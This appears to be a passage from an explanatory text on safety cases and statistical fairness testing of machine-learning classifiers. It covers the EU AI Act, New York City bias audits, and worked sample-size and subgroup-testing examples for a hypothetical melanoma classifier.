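People who write a safety case usually want the system to be released, so they are supporting a conclusion they already favour. Leveson (2011), a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that this invites confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that fits one's expectations. She recommends that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

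The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although the type had a safety case. The official inquiry, Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" had undermined work on the safety case. It proposed "risk cases", shorter documents that the operators write and understand themselves.

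SMIRK's safety case may contain a mild form of the same problem. Borg and colleagues noticed in the verification results that accuracy was slightly lower for children, called them the "most troublesome" part of the data, and showed that the limits still held for them. They did not make the same calculation for the construction worker. This could be an oversight, but they had no reason to look further for the claim they were defending.

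One remedy is to include possible objections, known as defeaters, in the argument. The author lists reasons why each claim might be false, and must either refute each reason with evidence or record it as a remaining doubt. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein developed this into a method called eliminative argumentation, and Bloomfield and Rushby made defeaters part of their approach, Assurance 2.0. A defeater for SMIRK might be that the miss rate is within the limit on average, but not for people in unusual clothes. To try to refute it, the team would have had to calculate the miss rate for each figure, and would have found the 9% rate.

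Defeaters do not help much if the author lists only the ones that are easy to refute, and there is little experimental evidence of how far they reduce bias. It is safer to have an outside reviewer list them, and to reward that reviewer for finding faults. Publication also helps. Few manufacturers release their detailed results, data and code, but Borg and colleagues did, so anyone can find the problems described above.

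### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes some of this work compulsory for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Article 10 requires the data for training, validation and testing to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups of people on whom the system will be used, and reflect the place and setting of use. Developers must check the data for gaps and for biases that could endanger people or lead to discrimination. These checks often require labels such as ethnicity, so under the Act developers may process sensitive personal data for this purpose, subject to strict conditions.

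The Act also requires developers to test a system before release against measures and thresholds that they have defined in advance. Their technical documentation must state the system's expected overall accuracy and its accuracy for specific groups. The instructions for organisations that use the system must include its performance for specific groups "when appropriate", a condition that is open to interpretation.

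These duties go further than the American rule for health software, which let developers choose any measure of fairness and required no thresholds. But the AI Act does not set a minimum accuracy or a maximum gap between groups, so a developer could define a lenient threshold, pass it and document the result correctly. Technical standards may narrow this freedom. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, developers assess their own compliance, without an outside tester. Authorities can therefore reject a system mainly after release, when developers have to report serious incidents and authorities can order a dangerous system off the market.

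The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in certain regulated products. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Most of the duties will not apply directly to an emergency braking system like SMIRK, because the Act leaves cars to the EU's vehicle approval rules. It only obliges the European Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new approval rules.

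### New York City's bias audits

New York City's rule is narrower and came into force much earlier. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants.

The auditor compares selection rates. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, the impact ratio is

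the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for tools that give scores. The requirement to report combinations is a strength because it covers intersectional subgroups. But auditors may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, and the law does not cover age or disability. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and continue to use the tool.

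Selection rates do not measure accuracy. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each are qualified. A tool selects 40 men, 36 of them qualified, and 40 women, 20 of them qualified. The impact ratio is 1, but the tool rejected 28% of the qualified men and 60% of the qualified women. An accuracy test would reveal this difference, but it requires knowing which rejected applicants could have done the job, and employers rarely find out. Selection rates are much easier to obtain, and a low ratio is still a good reason to investigate.

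Few employers have published audits. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do, so an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer is violating the law, uses no such tool, or has concluded that its tool is exempt.

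The city has done little to find out. It relies mainly on complaints, and applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they do not know exists. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

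## What the two test suites need to contain

Neither AMLAS nor the EU AI Act specifies which tests a model must pass, so the developer has to choose them. Suppose a company has trained a classifier on 40,000 close-up photographs of skin lesions from five clinics, and twelve other clinics plan to use it. The classifier estimates the probability that a lesion is melanoma. If the probability is above a set threshold, the patient sees a dermatologist within two weeks. Otherwise the patient goes home. One suite tests how much the classifier depends on its training data, and the other tests whether it works for every group of patients.

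### The data suite

| Test | Question | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap checks | Do the test photographs show lesions or patients from the training set? | Training photographs and patient numbers |
| Leave-one-clinic-out | How much worse is the classifier at a clinic that supplied no training data? | Training data labelled by clinic; ability to retrain |
| Repeated training | How much do results vary with the random seed and the choice of patients? | Training data; ability to retrain |
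| Altered subgroup shares | Would more photographs of a group improve results for it? | Training data labelled by subgroup; ability to retrain |
| Shortcut tests | Does the classifier respond to ink, rulers or cameras? | Ability to run the classifier on chosen photographs |

A clinic that only buys the classifier can run only the shortcut tests, though it can also try the classifier on its own patients.

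Checks for overlap between the training and test data come first because overlap can make every later result unreliable. Collections of skin images often contain several photographs of one lesion. *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh, 2024) examined a popular collection whose 10,015 photographs show only 7,470 lesions. In a widely used split, 886 photographs showed lesions that appeared in both the training and test sets. A similarity search followed by inspection found 18 more pairs of photographs that showed the same lesion under different lesion numbers. The company should therefore split its data by patient and search for near-duplicates.

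The study does not show how much the overlap inflated scores. When Abhishek and colleagues moved the repeated lesions into the training set, one network's accuracy rose from 73.5% to 82.5%, but the move also enlarged the training set and changed the test set. On separate test images from a public competition, the accuracy was 67.6%. To measure the inflation, the company would keep the test set fixed and retrain after replacing the related photographs with the same number of unrelated ones.

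For the leave-one-clinic-out test, the company trains a model without one clinic's photographs, tests it on that clinic's patients, and repeats this for all five clinics. The company must set the decision threshold using data from the other four clinics, because a new customer would have no labelled data for setting it. The company also trains comparison models on the same number of photographs, including some from the omitted clinic but none of its test patients.

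Abhishek and colleagues' results on a second collection show why training sets must be the same size. The collection covers 114 skin conditions and comes from two online atlases. Accuracy was 24.1% on a random test set, 16.6% on all the images from one atlas and 5.2% on all those from the other. But the model with 5.2% accuracy had only 2,175 training images, about a quarter as many as the model tested on the random set, so leaving that atlas out of training may explain only part of the drop.

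### Splitting the variance

The company also has to know how much its results would vary if it trained again. It makes ten new training sets by drawing patients at random with replacement, and trains five models with different seeds on each. It then tests all 50 models on the same photographs and measures each model's sensitivity, the share of melanomas it flags.

Suppose the sensitivities of models trained on the same set have a variance of 2.25, which is a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The ten sets' average sensitivities have a variance of 4.45. Each average still contains a fifth of the seed variance, because it covers five models. The variance due to the choice of patients is therefore

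4.45 − 2.25/5 = 4.0

The total variance for a single model is 2.25 + 4.0 = 6.25, which gives a standard deviation of 2.5 points. About 36% of the variance comes from the seed and 64% from the choice of patients. The company can reduce the seed's contribution by averaging the outputs of several models, but it needs more patients to reduce the rest.

The company uses only fifty runs, compared with the 300,000 behind the datamodels for CIFAR-10, because it wants to measure the overall spread and not the effect of each photograph. With ten training sets, the true standard deviation of the averages could be 30% smaller or 80% larger than the estimate. Redrawing patients from the same five clinics also cannot show what would happen at a sixth clinic.

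### Subgroup shares and shortcuts

To find out whether it should collect more photographs of darker-skinned patients, the company varies their share of the training data while keeping the total fixed. Suppose it trains five models at each of three shares, 5%, 15% and 30%, and their average sensitivity for darker-skinned patients is 78%, 85% and 86%. If the standard deviation between models trained at the same share is 2.5 points, the difference between two averages of five has a standard error of 2.5 × √(2/5), or 1.6 points. The rise from 78% to 85% is much larger than chance would explain, but the rise from 85% to 86% could easily be chance. Raising the share to 15% would be worth the money, and there is no good evidence for going further.

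Abhishek and colleagues ran a more extreme version of this test, training models only on the two lightest of the six Fitzpatrick skin types. These models were 7 points less accurate on type III than models trained on a random mix, and 15 to 20 points less accurate on types IV to VI. Their training set was a third smaller and the test images differed, but neither difference obviously explains the larger losses on darker skin.

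For the shortcut tests, the company edits photographs by removing surgeons' ink marks from pictures of melanomas, pasting them beside harmless lesions, adding rulers, and swapping the dark corners that different cameras leave. As a control, it alters equally large patches of plain skin. It can also cover the lesion completely. If the classifier still has an AUC of 0.70, something around the lesion predicts the diagnosis. This could be ink, but it could also be sun damage, which is a real risk factor, so the company should investigate the result before deciding whether the classifier fails. The edits are necessary even if the classifier does well at new clinics, because ink marks, like chest drains, may be common there too.

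### A criterion for the data suite

The company writes its main acceptance criterion before testing:

*For each of the five clinics, leaving that clinic out of training raises the share of its melanomas that the classifier misses by less than 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, compared with training on equally many photographs that include the clinic.*

A difference of five percentage points means one more missed melanoma in every 20. The clinics have to decide whether that is acceptable, because the answer can't be calculated.

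The confidence requirement makes the criterion stricter for small samples. Suppose a clinic has 400 melanomas in its test set, and the models trained with and without its data disagree on 6% of them. The difference between their miss rates has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so an observed increase of up to 3 points would pass. With 100 melanomas, the limit would be 1 point. These figures don't include variation between training runs, so the company should average the miss rates of several models trained with the clinic's data and several trained without it.

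### Choosing groups, measures and limits

The company should choose groups in which it has reason to expect poor performance. Skin type affects how a lesion looks. Age matters because older skin has more harmless spots that resemble melanoma. Body site matters because melanomas on palms and soles look unusual and make up a larger share of melanomas in darker-skinned people. Camera type matters because clinics use different cameras. Two sexes, four age bands and six skin types alone give 48 intersectional groups, so the company has to decide in advance on the few groups in which a poor result would fail the classifier and which groups it will only explore.

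The labels limit how fine the groups can be. In the collection of 114 conditions, Abhishek and colleagues found 1,425 pairs of very similar images, nearly all of them duplicates. The two images had different skin-type labels in 803 of the pairs, and the labels were more than one step apart in 199. Merging the six types into "lighter" and "darker", as Buolamwini and Gebru did, removes many of these disagreements.

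Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, choose the measure by asking who reads a score, what action follows, and whom each kind of error harms. For sepsis alerts, they compare the share of missed cases at a fixed alarm rate, since late treatment can kill. For predictions of death in hospital, they also consider false positives, which could lead doctors to discuss end-of-life care too early. In the lesion example, a patient with a false negative goes home with a cancer that may spread, while a false positive leads to an unnecessary appointment and perhaps a small scar. The classifier should therefore pass or fail on its false negative rate, or miss rate, at the actual threshold. The company also reports the false positive rate, because a group with many false alarms will have more needless biopsies.

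The limit can come from current practice. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, suggest looking at how unequal the existing system is before setting a tolerance. If the clinics' doctors now miss 10% of melanomas at first sight, 10% is a defensible upper limit on the classifier's miss rate in every group. But if the doctors miss more melanomas in darker-skinned patients, setting each group's limit at the doctors' rate for that group would preserve the inequality.

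### How many cases a group needs

An error rate of 10% measured on 100 cases has a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 100) = 0.059

or about 6 percentage points either way. The true rate could be anything from 4% to 16%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

Comparing two groups takes more. Singh and colleagues give a formula which, for groups of equal size with error rates p₁ and p₂, becomes

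cases per group = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here z₁ is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). For rates of 5% and 10%, the formula gives about 430 cases per group. For a miss rate, only melanomas count as cases. If one photograph in 20 shows a melanoma, the company needs about 8,600 photographs from each group.

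Testing all 48 cells adds the problem of multiple comparisons. If the classifier worked equally well for everyone and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁸, or 91%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives about 0.001 and raises z₁ to 3.28. The requirement then rises to about 930 melanomas per cell, or nearly 45,000 in total, which is more than the number of photographs in the training set. Comparing each cell with all other patients, rather than with another cell of the same size, would reduce the requirement to about 620 per cell, still far more than could be collected for most cells.

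Small cells therefore often produce no finding even when the classifier fails there. In an experiment in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a test certified a planted gap of 15 points in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members, and in about 95% when it had 120. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how extreme a result must be at each group size to count as evidence. For a very small group, even the worst possible result may not be extreme enough. If the classifier misses 10% of melanomas overall and a cell contains one melanoma, the classifier would miss it one time in ten even if it did no worse in that cell, so a miss would not show that it does worse there.

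Roy and colleagues point out that an audit can find no gap because none exists, because the auditor examined the wrong features, or because the group was too small, and that the result looks the same in each case. A report should therefore give the number of cases and the smallest gap the test could have detected. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating a group without a significant result as unresolved, then collecting more data or merging the group with similar ones.

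### Estimates for small groups

Statistical offices have long had to estimate poverty or unemployment for districts with few survey respondents. The Fay–Herriot model, from 1979, combines a small group's own result with a prediction based on the other groups:

smoothed rate = γ × own rate + (1 − γ) × predicted rate, where γ = σ² / (σ² + d)

Here d is the sampling variance of the group's own rate, and σ² describes how far groups' true rates typically lie from the prediction. Suppose the classifier misses 8 of 40 melanomas in one group, or 20%, and the pattern across age, sex and skin type predicts 10%. If the sampling standard deviation is 4.7 points and σ is 3 points, γ is 0.29 and the smoothed rate is 12.9%. If the group had 400 melanomas and the same 20% miss rate, γ would be 0.8 and the smoothed rate 18%.

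Smoothing is accurate on average but can hide the group a tester is looking for. If the true miss rate in the cell of 40 is 20%, the smoothed figure of 12.9% is falsely reassuring. The company can use smoothed rates to decide where to collect more cases, but it should not pass a cell on the basis of a smoothed rate.

Prediction-powered inference uses a program's predictions to reduce the number of expert labels needed. Suppose one subgroup has 2,000 photographs, and a second program predicts whether the classifier got each one wrong, giving a predicted error rate of 8%. Dermatologists then examine a random sample of 100 and find an error rate of 11%, where the program had predicted 9%. The prediction was 2 percentage points too low on the sample, so the corrected estimate for the whole subgroup is 10%. This correction removes any systematic error in the predictions, but poor predictions add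 noise to the estimate.

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, compared these methods on a language model's answers to 9,324 benchmark questions of 34 types. They made estimates from random samples of 10%, about 27 questions per type, and checked them against the full results. The typical error was 8.2 percentage points without any adjustment. Prediction-powered inference raised it to 10.6 points when the predictions were the answers of a weaker, older model. A version that gives poor predictions less weight avoided this increase. The best method reduced the error to 5.9 points by combining that version with smoothing across related question types and using each question's past difficulty as the prediction. Smoothing towards a common average, with no other information about the types, helped very little.

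These methods depend on a random sample, and medical labels seldom come from one. Kawano and colleagues deliberately drew biased samples from a set of rated chatbot replies, choosing rejected replies about twice as often as others. The resulting bias did not shrink as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less often than they should. Clinical samples are biased in a similar way because clinics mostly biopsy lesions that already look suspicious. A melanoma that both the doctor and the classifier miss may never enter the test set. To find such cases, the company would have to arrange a second examination and follow-up for a random sample of the patients who were sent home.

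A generative model can also produce artificial test cases for a rare group. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) trained such a model on the available test data and used its output to estimate accuracy for small groups in medical and financial tables. For intersectional groups, the estimates had an average error of 11.9, compared with 20.3 using real test data alone. The method borrows patterns from larger groups, as smoothing does, and van Breugel and colleagues warn that it may fail when a group has only a handful of real cases.

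Results for skin images are less encouraging. In *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, Watanabe, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) generated 81,600 artificial melanomas, 850 for each of 96 combinations of sex, age and skin type, and ran three public classifiers on them. Each classifier had a higher detection rate for the same sex on artificial images as on real ones. But for the classifier MelaNet, the gap between the best and worst skin types was 13 points on artificial images and 34 on real ones, and the worst group was type IV on one set and type V on the other.

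Watanabe and colleagues nevertheless judge the trends similar. They also note that the artificial images did not get darker with skin type, and attribute this partly to variation in lighting, which affects real images too. The comparison on real images is itself weak. The three classifiers' detection rates for type I were 12.5%, 31.25% and 68.75%, all multiples of one sixteenth, so this group may have had only 16 images. The lesion company could use artificial images to look for possible weaknesses, but not to show that the classifier is safe for darker-skinned patients.

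### Searching for hidden subgroups

The simplest way to search is to have a dermatologist look through the classifier's mistakes. A radiologist discovered the importance of chest drains this way. Programs can help when there are thousands of mistakes or when a problem affects only cases with a particular combination of features.

Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, describe a search that builds a tree. Applied to the lesion classifier, it would work as follows:

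1. Sort the patients by one recorded feature, such as age, and compare how actual melanomas and predicted risk accumulate along it. If the predictions are right at every age, the two curves coincide. Record the largest distance between them.
2. Shuffle the patients' ages 500 times and repeat the comparison, to see how large a distance chance would produce.
3. Do the same for every other feature, and choose the one with the strongest evidence after correcting for the number of features.
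4. Split the patients at the value of that feature where the discrepancy is greatest, for example at age 70, and repeat the search within each part.

In simulations with 1,000 cases, the method made a false split in 4.8% of runs where no problem existed. It made at least one split in 94% of runs with large errors in predicted risk, but it usually missed small errors. Neher and Wolfson also applied it to six models that predict death after a heart attack. In one model, it found a group that nobody would be likely to choose in advance. The model underestimated the risk for 5,013 patients outside the United States who had waited longer for treatment and had no earlier cardiovascular disease.

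The search can use only recorded features, so the company should record the camera, body site, visible ink, hair and image sharpness, even if the classifier never receives them as separate inputs.

The worst group found in a search also tends to look worse than it is. Suppose the company examines 200 groups of 50 melanomas each, and the true miss rate is 10% in all of them. The worst group will typically have 11 or 12 misses, a rate above 20%, by chance alone. Neher and Wolfson treat their findings as exploratory and check them on patients the search did not use. The company should do the same, and add any confirmed group to the permanent suite.

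### Calibration and equal error rates

Clinics may want the classifier to be calibrated in every group, so that 40% of patients with a 40% score have melanoma, and also to have equal error rates across groups. If melanoma is more common in some groups than in others, an imperfect classifier generally cannot do both.

Suppose the classifier gives only two scores, 40% and 2.5%, and each is exactly right in both groups. Patients who score 40% see a dermatologist.

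| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with melanoma | 100 | 40 |
| Patients with the 40% score | 200 (80 with melanoma) | 40 (16 with melanoma) |
| Patients with the 2.5% score | 800 (20 with melanoma) | 960 (24 with melanoma) |
| False negative rate | 20% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 13.3% | 2.5% |

A given score indicates the same risk in both groups, but the classifier misses three times as large a share of melanomas in group B. To match group A's error rates, it would have to flag 32 of the 40 melanomas and 128 of the 960 harmless lesions in group B. Then only 20% of the flagged patients in group B would have melanoma, compared with 40% in group A, so the same score could no longer indicate the same risk in both groups.

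The conflict follows from arithmetic. The share of flagged patients who are ill is

prevalence × sensitivity / [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate]

If sensitivity and the false positive rate are equal and above zero in both groups, a difference in prevalence must change the positive predictive value, which is the share of positive results that are correct. This matters for melanoma, which is much rarer in darker-skinned people. Better data reduce the conflict between equal error rates and equal predictive values by reducing errors, and a classifier that makes no errors has no such conflict.

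The choice depends on how people use the output. A dermatologist who weighs the probability against other evidence needs calibration. In the example, the score determines who sees a dermatologist, so missed melanomas matter more. Instead of demanding equal rates, the company can set an upper limit on misses in every group and lower the common threshold until all groups meet it, though this leads to more appointments. Lowering the threshold doesn't change anyone's probability, so it doesn't affect calibration.

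### A criterion for the subgroup suite

On this reasoning, the company adopts the following criterion:

*At the threshold used in clinics, the classifier misses fewer than 10% of melanomas in lighter-skinned and darker-skinned patients in each of three age bands, with 95% confidence for each of the six groups.*

Singh and colleagues note that a developer can require evidence that the model is fair, instead of assuming it is fair until there is evidence that it isn't. Unlike NPL's criterion for face recognition, such a test is harder to pass with fewer cases. With 180 melanomas in a group, the classifier would pass if it missed no more than 11, or 6%. A classifier with a true miss rate of 5% would pass about four times in five.

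The classifier has to pass in all six groups, however. With 180 melanomas in each, even a classifier with a true rate of 5% everywhere would pass all six only about 28% of the time. With about 310 per group, its chance of passing all six would be close to 80%. The significance level doesn't need to be stricter, because failing in one group is enough to fail the classifier.

If a group has too few cases to show whether the rate is above or below 10%, its result is unresolved. The clinics would then send every patient in that group to a dermatologist until the company has more data. Good results for other groups cannot compensate, whereas SMIRK's results for the construction worker were averaged with better ones.

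### Where each result belongs

The existing documents have room for most of these results, but none has room for all the detail.

| Result | Datasheet | Model card | Full test report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Composition: redundancies and recommended split | Evaluation data | Search method and every match |
| Leave-one-clinic-out | Collection: clinics and dates | Quantitative analyses: miss rate by clinic | Every run, threshold and comparison model |
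| Repeated training | | Metrics: total variation | Variance from seeds and from patients |
| Altered shares | Composition: size of each subgroup | Training data | Results at each share |
| Shortcuts | Composition: ink, rulers and other noise | Caveats and recommendations | Edited photographs and controls |
| Subgroup miss rates | Composition: how people assigned group labels | Quantitative analyses: rates with intervals | Counts for every cell; unresolved groups |
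| Hidden subgroups | | Factors, once confirmed | Features searched; results on fresh data |
| Acceptance criteria | | Metrics: limits and pass or fail | Reasons, date and any later change |

A shorter format could make the main results easier to find. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a brief summary of a model's tests to accompany its model card. The summary lists the types of input and output tested, the languages, the capability and safety results, and any footnotes. For each result, the developer names the ability or risk, the benchmark and the measure. Dhar and colleagues want the card to appear wherever people obtain the model. When they filled one in for the language model OLMo 2, the only safety result they could find was an average across six datasets, which does not show how the model did on any one risk.

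EvalCards are designed for language models and have no separate field for subgroups or training data. The company could enter overall sensitivity as a capability, put the six groups' miss rates under safety, and list unresolved groups in the footnotes. The cards are designed to let developers report whatever tests they have run, without requiring particular ones. This makes the format easy to adopt, but a developer who never tested darker-skinned patients could still complete every field. The company therefore has to set its acceptance criteria separately, before it fills in the card. Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2022) make a similar point in *DC-Check* about datasheets and model cards, which people usually write after the work is done. Developers use their checklist to consider data, training, testing and deployment before development starts.

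### Objections

Patients may not want a company to record their skin type or ethnicity, and a leak could harm them. The company can reduce the risk by asking for consent, labelling only the test patients where possible, and having each clinic run the tests and return only counts. It should also withhold very small counts from public reports, since a count of one elderly patient may identify her. If the company left the labels out altogether, it could not measure gaps between groups.

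Guessing group labels from photographs can introduce errors that make a classifier look fairer than it is. Suppose two equally large groups have miss rates of 5% and 15%, and the guessed labels put 20% of each group in the other. The measured rates would be 7% and 13%, a gap of 6 percentage points instead of 10.

Developers can also tune a classifier to a fixed suite. A classifier with a true miss rate of exactly 10% has about a 5% chance of passing the test for one group by luck. If the company tried 20 such versions and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 64%. Versions of the same classifier tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure would be lower, but repeated attempts still weaken the test. An outside tester should therefore hold the photographs, record every attempt and replace some of the cases each year. The measures and limits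 can stay the same. Some old cases should remain so that the tester can tell whether a worse result comes from a worse classifier or a harder test.

The strongest objection is that no suite fits all uses. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 comparisons between language models on the ranking site LMArena. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI, and the models' ranking changed with the type of prompt. More than 1,000 prompts were simple greetings, and users still picked a winner in 79% of those. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets people choose how much each type of prompt counts. They tried it with only ten people, so it is unclear whether it leads to better choices.

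The lesion company can offer clinics something similar by publishing results for each group, which a clinic can weight by its own mix of patients. But reweighting works only for patients and equipment the suite covers. A clinic that wants patients to send photographs from their own phones would need new test cases and its own limit on how many melanomas the classifier may miss.
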